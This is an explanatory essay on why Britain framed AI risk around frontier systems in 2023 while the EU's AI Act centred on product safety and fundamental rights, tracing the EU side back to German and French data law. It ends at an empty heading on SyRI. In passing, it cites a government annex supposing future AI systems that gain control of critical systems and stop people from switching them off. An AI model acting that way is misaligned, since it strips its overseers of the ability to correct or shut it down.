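# Why Britain and continental Europe framed AI risk differently

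## What are the frontier-risk and rights framings of AI?

In 2023 the British government and the European Union (EU) focused on different risks from artificial intelligence (AI). British ministers centred their AI diplomacy on severe harm from the most advanced systems, up to and including human extinction. EU legislators were finishing the AI Act, a regulation that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed in April 2021. The Act deals with AI mainly through product safety and fundamental rights.

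Framing AI means choosing which problem it poses, and that choice largely determines who is seen as at risk and who should act. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifesto-like texts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects superhuman AI to destroy humanity unless people control it, and wants an international halt or strict controls. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies harm to marginalised groups, wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems. The investor Marc Andreessen treats regulation itself as the danger. In these texts, the disagreement over remedies starts with a disagreement about what the problem is. The comparison is weak evidence of what governments believe, however, because it covers only one text per camp and no government wrote any of them.

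### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass death or large-scale disruption that stops short of extinction. An engineered pandemic that killed fifty million people would be catastrophic, but it would be existential only if humanity never recovered.

"Frontier AI" has been the British government's chosen term since mid-2023. Its October 2023 discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, defined it as general-purpose models that can do many different tasks and that equal or surpass the most advanced models of the day. At the time this meant mostly large language models, which learn to predict the next word from huge quantities of text, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. The threshold therefore rises as models improve. The definition also depends on what a model can do, not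 on how it is used. Officials excluded AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, because it does only one kind of task, however well.

The frontier-risk framing treats AI chiefly as a source of severe harm from very capable models, through misuse or loss of human control. It does not require a belief that extinction is likely. *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), from the UK Government Office for Science, found "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future systems, but also reported that many experts thought one highly unlikely. To pose such a threat, systems would have to outpace safeguards, gain control of critical systems and prevent people from switching them off. Both British papers carry a notice that they are not statements of government policy, so they are better evidence of how officials described the problem than of what ministers had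 decided to do.

The rights framing treats AI mainly as a threat to interests the law already protects, such as privacy, equality, dignity and due process. The label is slightly too narrow for the AI Act, which also covers ordinary physical safety. In the European Commission's *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021), Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, said the rules would intervene "when the safety and fundamental rights of EU citizens are at stake".

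### The AI Act as the Commission proposed it

The European Commission's 2021 draft regulation sorted uses of AI by risk. The *Explanatory Memorandum* that accompanied the legal text lists three levels: unacceptable, high, and low or minimal. The web page that announced the draft, *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), lists four because it separates limited from minimal risk. The four-level version is easier to follow.

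| Level | Typical uses | What the draft required |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Harmful subliminal manipulation; social scoring by public authorities; live facial recognition by police in public places, with narrow exceptions | A ban |
| High | Safety components of machinery, toys or medical devices; AI for hiring, school admissions, credit scoring, welfare decisions or border control | Checks before sale and monitoring afterwards |
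| Limited | Chatbots, emotion recognition, deepfakes | Disclosure to the people affected |
| Minimal | Spam filters, video games | Nothing compulsory |

Pingen (2021) gives chatbots and spam filters as examples of the two lower levels. The Commission expected the vast majority of AI systems to fall into the lowest level, according to its press release (reposted by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce).

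Most of the draft law's requirements applied to high-risk systems. A system could be high-risk because it was a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that already needed an outside body's approval. A stand-alone system could also be high-risk if it served a purpose listed in Annex III, where the main concern was fundamental rights. In both cases the provider had to meet requirements on data quality, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and security before putting the system on the market. Providers of most stand-alone systems would check their own compliance. Among these systems, the Commission wanted third-party checks only for those used for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Fines could reach 30 million euros or 6 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, according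 to Artzt's *How the EU and UK diverge in regulating AI*.

The most important criterion for the comparison with Britain is "intended purpose", which the European Commission took from existing product safety law. A system's risk class depended on what its provider intended it for and how people would use it. A model that can rank job applicants, write poems and explain chemistry has no single intended purpose. Under the April 2021 draft, the same model could be subject to a full set of duties in a hiring product and almost none in a video game. Legislators later added separate rules for general-purpose models.

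### One hiring tool and one general model

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants by their CVs, and the software marks women down because its training data came from years when employers mostly hired men.

Under the rights framing, this is close to the standard case. The harm is discrimination and the loss of a livelihood. The victim is a particular applicant, who has a right to equal treatment and to a remedy even if she never learns why nobody called her. Annex III covered it almost by name. *The EU Proposed Regulation on AI*, a commentary on the blog of the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer, quotes the entry on "screening or filtering applications". An inspector can ask for evidence such as the training data, the technical documentation, the logs and the error rates for men and women. The provider checks the product before sale. After that, a national market surveillance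 authority takes over, the same sort of body that takes unsafe toasters off the market, and authorities that protect fundamental rights can demand the documentation or ask for a technical test. The commentary agreed that work systems belonged in the high-risk class but called the draft far from sufficient to protect workers.

Someone who starts from frontier risk has less to say about this tool. If it is a simple program that only ranks CVs, it falls outside the definition of frontier AI. If the company built it on a large general model, its bias is relevant, but as a symptom of a problem with the model. In the discussion paper, the UK government named job recruitment as a field where biased decisions can do profound harm, and warned that deleting race and gender from the training data rarely helps, since a model can infer them from names and addresses. It then described such discrimination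 as "a kind of alignment problem", where alignment means making AI systems behave as their developers intend. On this account the applicant is still the victim, but the remedy is research on models rather than enforcement against a seller.

A British applicant still had some protection. In 2023 the government planned to rely on existing regulators, and Artzt lists the data protection and human rights authorities among those it expected to apply general AI principles in their own fields. He also warns of gaps in the parts of the economy that no regulator covers.

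A very capable general model can write working code, help troubleshoot a laboratory experiment and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Under the frontier-risk framing, the harm it could cause is a large cyberattack, a biological weapon or a loss of human control. The victims would be whole populations, and nobody can name them in advance. Because the worst of these events has never happened, the evidence has to come from tests of what the model can do, expert judgement, scenarios and secret intelligence. In the UK government's October 2023 press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, officials said that their report drew on intelligence assessments. A national technical team that can examine models for itself acts on these risks, working with the developers and other governments. Britain created one, the AI Safety Institute (AISI),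 as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts.

A regulator who begins from rights looks at how the same model is used. If an employer uses it to rank job applicants, it is a high-risk system. If a shop uses it to answer customers, the shop has to tell them that they are talking to a machine. The victims are the applicants and customers, and the evidence is about what happened to them. None of the areas in Annex III covered a model that might help a stranger make a pathogen.

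The two framings differ most over what counts as enough evidence. The European Commission reserved Annex III for systems whose risks "have already materialised or are likely to materialise in the near future". The UK government started from risks it could not rule out. Its science office consulted more than 50 experts and built five scenarios for 2030. It stressed that these were not predictions, and it deliberately left out any largely benign future because most of the experts thought policy would have to intervene. This is a reasonable way to stress-test a plan but a poor way to estimate how probable a disaster is. The office also acknowledged that many of the experts who expected human-level AI soon had a commercial interest in it. According to the discussion paper, it was still unclear in October 2023 whether frontier models added anything to a web search on biological weapons, since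 no study had yet controlled for that.

A standard based on harms that have already occurred has the opposite weakness. It works well for hiring and credit, where there are past cases to learn from, but it will come too late for any danger whose first instance is also the worst.

A government can use both framings. The British discussion paper covers bias, jobs and misinformation as well as weapons. The Commission's draft classed AI that helps run water, gas and electricity supplies as high-risk because a failure could endanger lives on a large scale. Supporters of the two framings disagree about which harms should get summits, staff and parliamentary time, and about vocabulary. In London in November 2023, the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, spoke of an old man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" Michael Frank of CSIS,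 a Washington think tank, records her remarks in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*.

### Who "Britain" and "the continent" are

"Britain" here means the British central government unless the text names someone else, and "the continent" means the EU institutions and the larger member states. Both terms are shorthand that leaves out a good deal of disagreement within each group.

Before 2023 official Britain mostly worried about the same things as Brussels. Ritchie and his co-authors, who themselves want a regulator for the most advanced AI, trace this through a series of documents. A House of Commons committee worried about biased systems in 2016. In 2018 a House of Lords committee considered superintelligent machines and decided that the real risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". A government paper of July 2022 told regulators to concentrate on high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical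 ones. It also said that "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself", a position close to the Commission's. The two sides disagreed in 2022 about the instrument. The EU wanted a binding law across the whole economy, while Britain wanted light guidance from the regulators it already had. British policy had given catastrophic risks some attention by then, since the National AI Strategy of 2021 ended with a proposal for future work on them.

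Brussels was no more united. The Commission's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected the first version of the draft law's impact assessment in December 2020 and passed it only after substantial revision. According to the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, 18 member states sent written comments on the opening articles when they began to negotiate. Campaigners criticised the draft from the other side. EDRi (2021), a network of European digital rights groups, sent the Commission a list of changes it thought necessary for the law to protect fundamental rights properly.

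### Three tests for an explanation

Both sides began by regulating uses of AI, so the main thing to explain is why British ministers changed their approach. There are many possible explanations, and most sound plausible in isolation, but a good one should pass three tests.

1. It fits the timing.
2. The cause was weaker on the continent, or absent there.
3. There is a route by which it reached an actual decision.

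Long-standing facts about Britain cannot by themselves explain a change that took months. DeepMind, the country's best-known AI company, has been in London since 2010, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, his book on the dangers of advanced AI, in 2014, and Britain voted to leave the EU in 2016. All three had already happened when the Lords called the risks mundane and when the government dismissed hypothetical dangers in July 2022. Each may have made the later change possible, but there must also have been a trigger.

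The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 cannot by itself explain why Britain and continental Europe responded differently, because people in Paris and Berlin could use it too. Ritchie and colleagues treat the release as the trigger, and the timing fits very well. But a full explanation will probably combine that shared shock with something particular to Britain that made ministers there react differently.

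A claim that ideas shaped policy needs to identify a route from one to the other, because both may have arisen in the same place by coincidence. The route could be an adviser with a post in the prime minister's office, a commissioned paper whose wording turns up in a policy, a budget, or a meeting after which a text changed. Talk alone does not qualify. As prime minister, Boris Johnson warned the United Nations in 2019 about "pink-eyed terminators", but Ritchie and colleagues find that no policy immediately followed. The same test applies to claims about continental Europe. Oldenburg and Papyshev write in one sentence that scholarship on present harms informed the AI Act. This may well be true, but they don't name there an official, draft or clause through which it did so.

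These tests are better at ruling out explanations than at showing how much each remaining one contributed, and several may remain. The route test is also more likely to detect influence that left written records. Advisers often persuade ministers in conversation, so a missing document weakens a claim but does not refute it.

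## What changed in British policy during 2023?

Between March and November 2023, British ministers made severe harm from advanced AI a central concern of their policy and created a public body to study it, but they did not propose a law to address it. The government had barely mentioned the subject in its March white paper. The first visible sign of change came eight weeks later, on 24 May.

### The March white paper

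*A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a UK government white paper published for comment on 29 March 2023, proposed that existing regulators each apply five principles, such as fairness and transparency, in their own fields. The principles would have no legal force at first, and ministers ruled out a new AI regulator. The foreword was by Michelle Donelan, the science and technology secretary, who wanted Britain to be "the best place in the world to build, test and use AI technology".

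Existential risk comes up in a box about a proposed central team that would monitor AI risks across the economy. The team would watch for "high impact but low probability" risks, such as biosecurity risks and existential risks from artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work). In the next paragraph of the box, officials wrote that a pro-innovation approach "involves tolerating a certain degree of risk". Still, the plan to monitor these risks went slightly further than the government's position in July 2022, when it had set hypothetical concerns aside.

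The worked examples show more clearly what concerned the drafters. In one, an invented firm called Good AI Recruitment Limited sells software that shortlists job applicants and may discriminate against groups that employers have seldom hired. The equality and data protection regulators would issue joint guidance, which could cover how to detect bias and how a rejected applicant might challenge the result. An official in Brussels would have recognised the problem and disagreed only about whether guidance was enough.

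Ministers thought it "premature to take specific regulatory action" on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. But they raised the possibility of requiring developers to report models over a certain size, measured by the computing power used to train them (compute), and asked for views on this in the consultation. They reasoned that compute is much easier to track than data or talent.

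The public excitement over ChatGPT was not enough on its own to change British policy. The white paper came out four months after the chatbot's release and discussed language models at some length, yet ministers kept the policy that their predecessors had followed since 2018. Slow drafting may explain part of this, since the National AI Strategy of 2021 had promised the white paper for 2022.

Specialists who read the white paper closely did not see a turn coming either. In *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023) treated it as a continuation of the sector-by-sector approach. They thought that approach could work because the risks of AI depend so much on where people use it. But they feared that the government's wish to promote innovation by weakening checks would undermine it, particularly for general-purpose systems that cut across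 sectors. They warned that Britain might end up "a reluctant follower, rather than a global leader". They also noted that the EU was having difficulties, since language models were forcing legislators to revise the draft AI Act. Their article came out on 26 May, two days after Sunak met the heads of three AI companies.

### Eight weeks in spring

Around the time of the white paper, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. Ritchie and colleagues recount that the signatories also asked for regulators dedicated to AI, strict certification, and rules on who is liable when AI causes harm. The signatories included Elon Musk, the British computer scientist Stuart Russell and Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor.

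In April Hogarth followed with a *Financial Times* essay on the need to slow the race to "God-like AI". He wrote that it would probably take a catastrophe to wake up the public and governments, a line Alexander Martin quotes in The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*.

In Parliament, the Conservative MP Damian Collins also cited the letter in a debate on data protection and argued that companies should have to demonstrate that their systems are safe. Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords committee that called the risks mundane in 2018, dismissed the white paper as "toothless exhortation by sectoral regulators to follow ethical principles" and complained that it left AI development unregulated wherever no regulator existed. Both men wanted binding duties, and neither argument depends on believing that AI could cause human extinction.

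On 24 May, Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to their joint statement, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (UK government, 2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges ‘Existential’ Risk Of AI* reported that this was the first time the prime minister had publicly acknowledged an existential threat from AI. It linked the threat to "superintelligent" AI, a word not used in the statement.

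The statement is weaker evidence of Sunak's own view than that headline suggests, because he issued it jointly with three company heads and its passage on risk listed topics they had discussed without drawing conclusions. In the same text the government defended the "agile response" of its white paper, and the executives agreed to help it use AI to improve public services. Two days later Sunak discussed opportunities for growth with Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023). By the end of May the government had added existential risk to its agenda without dropping any of its plans for growth.

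On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American research non-profit, released a one-sentence statement. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three executives who had met Sunak signed it. So did Geoffrey Hinton, a British pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind these models. He had just resigned from Google to speak freely about the risks.

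Downing Street used the phrase "existential threats" in an official text six days before the extinction statement appeared, so the statement cannot explain that step, though it may have made later ones easier. Ritchie and colleagues, citing a 2024 article, report that when the three executives met Sunak in May, they argued that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI. That argument bears more directly on what Sunak did next. The Lords committee had suggested a London summit on AI ethics in 2018, but nothing came of it at the time.

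### A Taskforce with a new purpose

In June Sunak announced that Britain would host the first international AI Safety Summit. He wanted the country to be "not just the intellectual home but the geographical home of global AI safety regulation". That month his government also put Hogarth in charge of a team that ministers had set up for a rather different purpose.

The Foundation Model Taskforce dates from the Integrated Review Refresh, an update of foreign and security strategy published shortly before the white paper. Ministers gave the taskforce £100 million and modelled it on the team behind Britain's Covid-19 vaccine programme. Their description of its purpose changed during the year.

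| When | What the government wanted the team to do |
|---|---|
| March, white paper | Build British capability in foundation models and secure the benefits |
| Spring, announcement of the £100 million | Ensure "sovereign capabilities" and wide use of safe, reliable models |
| 24 May, joint statement | Help improve public services, and develop approaches to AI safety that other countries could draw on |
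| 7 September, first progress report | Evaluate risk from the most advanced models |
| November, as AISI | Test advanced models so that sudden progress does not take Britain or humanity by surprise |

The government's description of its AI taskforce included safety from the spring, but by September it no longer mentioned sovereign capabilities or wide use. It is unclear from the published record whether Hogarth changed the mission or ministers chose him because they had already changed their minds. He wrote that the prime minister had given the team its mission, which suggests the change came from ministers, but the chairman of a new government body would probably write that in any case.

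In the September document (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023), Hogarth also explained the new name by pointing to "potentially significant frontier risks". A system that approaches human ability at writing software could make cyberattacks more dangerous, and one that becomes better at modelling biology could make biological threats more dangerous. The words "existential" and "extinction" do not occur in the document. About three and a half months after Sunak and the executives had discussed "existential threats", the funded team was working on kinds of misuse that national security officials could recognise from their existing work.

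When Sunak announced a world summit on AI safety, his government employed almost nobody who could examine a frontier model. Hogarth found a department of roughly 1,500 civil servants that had only one researcher with frontier AI experience, three years of it. Eleven weeks later he counted more than 50 years of such experience among his staff and called this an order-of-magnitude gain. This measure exaggerates the gain, since a few senior hires can add decades. Many of the recruits and partners came from organisations already concerned with extreme risks.

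Hogarth reported jointly to the prime minister and the science secretary, and his director came from the prime minister's private office, so ideas about AI risk had a short route to the people making decisions. The Taskforce also worked on issues other than catastrophe. Two people on secondment from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that designs new ways of governing technology, were to develop social evaluations of frontier models.

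In the same month, the government closed the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's advisory board of eight experts. Ministers had founded the centre in 2018, when it seemed it might become an independent body with legal powers to scrutinise the public sector's use of algorithms. The Record reported that the government did not announce the closure and updated the board's web page without alerting subscribers. Neil Lawrence, the board's interim chair and a Cambridge professor, said that nobody had talked to him beforehand. He called Hogarth's concern with artificial general intelligence "a misleading framing" because it leaves open what regulators should do now. The department replied that members had served fixed terms and that it would consult a wider group of experts.

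The evidence is mixed on whether the closure and the renaming were a single decision by ministers to shift attention from present harms to future ones. A former senior official at the centre told The Record that it had lost support over several years, during which it worked under four prime ministers and seven secretaries of state. One of its most mature projects was a standard for public bodies to record the algorithms they use in decisions. A board member was surprised that the government had not promoted this standard in its March white paper, published when frontier risk was still getting little attention. The centre was the part of government closest to the rights framing, and it was already weak when the Taskforce began to grow, so the turn to frontier risk can explain at most the last stage of its decline.

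### Bletchley and the AI Safety Institute

In a speech at the Royal Society in London in October, Sunak said that only the companies building frontier models were testing them, and that those companies did not fully understand what they had made. He did not want to leave them "marking their own homework". Hogarth had used the same metaphor in September to argue for government testing. The expression is common in Britain, so the overlap is weak evidence of influence, but it is one of the few places where Sunak's language matches the Taskforce's.

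The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Officials limited it to the safety of the most advanced general-purpose models. According to CSIS, they justified this by saying that existing forums, such as the G7 and the OECD, concentrated on other aspects of AI or consisted of rich countries. Nine of the countries that attended, including China, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, belonged to none of the main forums.

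Delegates discussed four kinds of risk:

- misuse, mainly by groups other than states
- capabilities that appear without warning as models grow
- loss of human control
- the effects of AI as it spreads through society, including bias, lost jobs and the concentration of economic power

The summit delegates' conclusions about loss of control were less alarming than the extinction statement. They described current systems as "relatively easily controlled" and said they "do not present an existential risk", but resolved to define decisions that people should not hand over to an AI system. Civil society groups objected that the summit's scope was too narrow. Most of those in town had not been invited, so they met elsewhere.

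The 29 signatories of the Bletchley Declaration, including the United States, China and the EU, noted the particular risk from frontier AI, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and agreed that safety needed a common approach. They took on no legal duties. Hawks in the Conservative Party had opposed inviting China, but Sunak's team thought an agreement without Chinese support would mean far less, according to Ritchie and colleagues. Having such a wide range of countries present also limited what delegates could usefully discuss. They discussed cyberattacks only by non-state groups, CSIS observed, while many of the people in Washington who work on AI and cybersecurity worried chiefly about China.

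At Bletchley, the EU joined Britain in signing a shared description of frontier risk while EU legislators were still negotiating the AI Act. Governments and developers also agreed to work together on testing models. An international panel would report regularly on the state of the science, and further summits would follow.

At the same time, the British government turned the Taskforce into AISI, with a mandate to carry out technical evaluations to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity". *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the government's response to the consultation on its white paper, described the institute as the first government-backed organisation of its kind in the world. Its £100 million in funding far exceeded what the United States or the EU gave their equivalents. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, later praised it for moving as quickly as a technology start-up,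 though he is not a neutral judge because AISI tests his company's models. AISI could test models only with the companies' agreement, since no British law required them to give access. Hogarth had reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had promised his researchers deep access.

### The law that ministers did not propose

In the Royal Society speech in October, Sunak also said that "the UK's answer is not to rush to regulate", and asked how a government could "write laws that make sense for something that we don't yet fully understand". Ministers had opposed early rules in March too, arguing that they would stifle innovation. Sunak still put innovation first, but he relied more on the argument that AI was not yet fully understood. Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, criticised the policy, saying that the prime minister had warned the public of risks that "could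 end our way of life" and still would not rush to act.

The government's position was less inconsistent than Kyle made it sound. A government that does not know what a model can do has good reason to hire people who can find out before it drafts duties for developers. But that does not justify inaction on reporting. In March the UK government had floated a requirement for developers to report their largest models, which would have helped the government learn about these models and affected only a handful of companies. President Biden ordered something similar for the most advanced American systems at about the time of the summit. British ministers did not take the idea further. In February 2024 they accepted that all countries would eventually want binding rules for such models, but judged that existing regulators were enough for the time being.

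The extinction statement proposed no remedy, but other warnings that spring did. The open letter called for a pause, certification and liability, Hogarth wanted to slow the race, and Collins wanted companies to prove that their systems were safe. Ministers accepted much of this account of the danger but adopted none of these remedies. They chose a summit and a testing team, which committed them to spending but put no duty on any company. An explanation of the British turn therefore has to account for a change in how ministers described AI and what they funded, but not in how they regulated it.

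### Cheung's explanation

In *Generative AI, generating crisis*, published in *Information, Communication & Society*, Cheung (2025) attributes the overall shift in British policy to a perceived crisis and to a frame that presented AI as a threat to the public interest of humanity. She argues that the release of prominent generative models in late 2022 and early 2023 spread concern about existential threats, and that policymakers perceived a crisis. Her analysis highlights the role of ideas, examining how policymakers came to understand the problem as well as which actors and interests were pressing them.

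The emphasis on perception fits the chronology. No AI disaster happened between 29 March and 24 May, and GPT-4 was already on the market when the white paper appeared. Over those eight weeks, the technology changed less than what prominent people were willing to say about it. Cheung calls the ability to put such a problem in front of policymakers "digital agenda-setting power" and regards it as a distinct form of power.

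Her phrase about humanity's public interest also helps explain why the two framings compete. Cheung argued in an earlier essay, *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest* (2024), that regulators should be clear about which public they mean before they act in its name. If the public is humanity, a job applicant whom a biased program rejects has no special claim on the government's attention. She also did not want fear of extinction to push aside "messier and more mundane" concerns about shared social life. She is a critic of the agenda whose rise she describes, though that does not discredit her account of what happened.

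Cheung's explanation, a perceived crisis, fits the timing of the British change but does not fully explain why Britain differed from the continent. Ulnicane's *Governance fix?* examines the controversies that followed ChatGPT through the G7's Hiroshima process and OECD reports as well as the British summit, so the alarm produced official responses well beyond London.

It is also hard to show that ideas caused the change in policy. The framing of AI risk may have persuaded ministers that AI was dangerous, or ministers who wanted a leading role in the world may have chosen the framing that offered one. Either would have produced much the same speeches and press releases. The meeting of 24 May fits both explanations, because the executives who discussed existential threats with Sunak also suggested that Britain could lead the summit.

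## Why did continental institutions begin from rights?

The European Commission's draft AI Act was about two years old when ChatGPT began to worry ministers in London. The Act's drafters drew on a body of law, some of it from the 1970s, about the use of computers in decisions about people. They also had to work within the powers of the EU, which can regulate products and personal data but leaves defence and intelligence to its member states. This legal background and the limits on EU powers largely explain why Brussels began with hiring, credit and welfare. They explain much less about the approach of Britain, which had most of the same law when its ministers changed their approach.

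### From a German census to the GDPR

Data protection law gives people specific things to ask for, and the list grew over about forty years.

| Rule | What a person can demand | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| German Basic Law, as judges read it in 1983 | That the state fix by statute what it will use her data for, and keep to it | Parliament can override the right for a stronger public interest |
| French data law, 1978 | To know and contest the data and reasoning behind an automated result used against her | For security and police files, an official checks on her behalf |
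| EU Data Protection Directive, 1995 | Not to face a significant decision that rests only on automated profiling, and to know the logic involved | Exceptions for contracts and for decisions that a law authorises |
| EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, Articles 7 and 8 | Respect for her private life, fair use of her data for stated purposes, access and correction | Binds member states only when they apply EU law |
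| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | A human who will step in, a chance to give her view, and a way to contest the decision | Exceptions for contracts, authorising laws and explicit consent |

West Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, opens by declaring human dignity inviolable and requiring all state authority to protect it. Article 2 adds a right to develop one's personality freely. The translation in Freedom of Research's *Excerpt from the Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (2019) shows that both articles bind the legislature as well as officials.

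Neither article mentions data. Judges made the connection in 1983, when the government planned a census with compulsory questions about religion, rent, jobs and the journey to work. Officials would also have used some of the answers to correct local registers of residents. In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983), the judges began by noting that computers could now store facts about someone indefinitely, retrieve them in seconds and combine them into a nearly complete profile that the person could neither check nor control. Someone who expects the authorities to record who attends a demonstration may stay at home, and the judges thought this harmed democracy as well as the person.

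The judges concluded that the right to develop one's personality, read together with human dignity, gives people the authority in principle to decide how others use their data. They called this "informational self-determination". The right was not absolute, and the government won most of the case. The judges upheld the census questions, provided Parliament added safeguards. They struck down the clauses that let officials compare the answers with the registers or pass them to other authorities before anonymising them.

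The German judges argued that once machines can link records, no piece of personal data is trivial, so the state has to specify in advance the purpose for which it will use the data. They made an exception for statistics, because nobody can list all the future uses of a census, and required other protections instead, such as early anonymisation. EU legislators met a similar difficulty forty years later with general-purpose AI models, though the AI Act's "intended purpose" test came from product safety law, not from the German judgment.

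*Privacy Law and History* (2013), from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the German right as a cornerstone of continental data protection. But the German state of Hesse had already passed a data protection act in 1970, and Garnett's *Informational self-determination and the semantics of personality* explains that the census judgment gave a constitutional foundation to laws that already existed. France legislated five years before the judgment, after an outcry in 1974 over SAFARI, a government plan to link official files through a single identification number. European data law was therefore not deduced from the dignity clause. In both countries, people feared what the state would do with its computers, and German judges used dignity to turn that fear into a right that an ordinary parliamentary majority could not repeal.

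The French law was stricter about automated decisions. Parliament's final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), barred judges from basing any assessment of a person's behaviour on an automated profile. Government offices and private firms could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for an assessment. The law also set up an independent commission of 17 members. Ministries generally had to ask for the commission's opinion before processing personal data, and if the opinion was unfavourable, they needed the agreement of the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, to proceed. The ban on automated judgments has lasted, and *Amendement n° CL104* (Forteza, 2018) restated it in almost the same words when French deputies revised the law forty years later.

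The French rule on automated decisions became European law through Article 15 of the 1995 directive. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, traces the article to the French statute and notes that very few countries had a similar rule before the directive. The rule was therefore more a French idea that the EU spread to its other members than a shared continental inheritance. Britain, one of those members, wrote it into its Data Protection Act of 1998.

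While drafting the directive, the Commission justified the rule by arguing that people lose any influence over an institution that judges them only by their "data shadow", and that officials may defer to a computer's result because it looks objective. Both concerns apply just as well to software that ranks job applicants today.

Article 15 was weaker in practice than it sounds. As Bygrave reads it, member states had to give people a right to object to automated decisions, but did not have to ban them. The rule covered only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it did not apply if a manager actively assessed the computer's result. Even after a successful objection, a firm only had to review its criteria and could keep them. The accompanying right to know the logic involved may have mattered more, because a firm that has to explain its system must first understand and document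 it. The AI Act later imposed similar documentation duties.

Article 22 of the GDPR, in *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), replaced Article 15. When an automated decision is based on a contract or consent, it guarantees the person affected a human reviewer and a way to contest the result. *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling* finds the new protection stronger on its face than the old one, though with doubts. *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a commentary by the German lawyer Thomas Helbing, ties the article to human dignity and explains that it stops people from becoming the mere object of a machine's decision. The judges of 1983 had used nearly the same phrase when they warned against reducing a person to a "mere information object".

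The Charter, binding since 2009, gave these rights force against EU legislators themselves. Its first article, like that of the Basic Law, declares human dignity inviolable. There is at least one visible link between the two documents, since Roman Herzog, a former president of the German constitutional court, chaired the convention that drafted the Charter. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice used Articles 7 and 8 to annul the EU's own directive on storing phone and internet records. After that, anyone drafting a digital law in Brussels had a practical reason to begin with fundamental rights, whatever their philosophy, because judges could otherwise strike the law down.

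### What the EU had the power to regulate

The EU can act only where its treaties give it the power. The Commission based the draft AI Act mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws so that its internal market works. For the limits on live facial recognition by police, it added Article 16, on data protection. To use Article 114, the Commission had to argue that different national rules would otherwise divide the market. It did so in the memorandum published with the draft, noting that some member states were already considering their own rules.

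The 1995 directive had combined rights and trade in the same way. Its first article told member states to protect privacy, then forbade them to restrict the flow of data to one another on privacy grounds. Common protection made free movement acceptable. The AI Act offers software companies much the same bargain, since a system that meets its requirements can be sold in every member state.

This legal basis made product-safety law a natural model. A company that sells hiring software must put a CE mark on it, as a toymaker must with a doll, and answer to the authorities that supervise the market. The 2021 draft gave rejected applicants no right to complain to those authorities or ask for an explanation, although legislators added both rights before adopting the Act in 2024. A law that people describe as rights-based therefore initially gave individuals fewer rights than the French statute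 of 1978. The Commission could reply that the GDPR already gave applicants rights.

Rights had more influence on which uses the Commission chose to regulate. Article 15 of the directive gave performance at work and creditworthiness as examples of what a computer might assess. The preamble singled out processing that could exclude people from "a right, benefit or a contract". The drafters wanted authorities to check such processing before it began, and expected there to be very little of it. The AI Act's high-risk list also includes hiring, credit and welfare, and the Act also relies on advance checks for a limited class of systems. The similarity suggests that the Act's drafters carried over existing concerns, although anyone who asked where automated decisions hurt people might have written a similar list.

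The EU had far less authority over security. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security solely to each member state. The 1995 directive had already excluded defence, state security and criminal law. In 2021 the Commission proposed exempting AI systems made or used exclusively for military purposes. National governments widened the exemption during the negotiations, and Article 2(3) of the final Act also exempts systems used exclusively for defence or national security.

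These limits probably affected how Commission officials saw AI as well as what they could do about it. British officials could draw on their own intelligence agencies when they assessed frontier AI in October 2023. A Commission official who wanted to present AI as a threat to national security would have had neither comparable evidence nor the legal power to act on it. It would have been easier to present AI as an unsafe product, because many Commission staff already worked on product safety.

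Although the EU has no security power, it can legislate against catastrophes by treating them as hazards of a product or plant. Its predecessor passed a law on major industrial accidents in 1982, after a chemical plant at Seveso in Italy released a cloud of dioxin. The final AI Act, an internal-market measure, covers large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. The division of powers also cannot explain why neither France nor Germany made human extinction the centre of its AI diplomacy in 2023, since both have intelligence agencies and full responsibility for their own security.

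### SyRI and the Dutch childcare scandal

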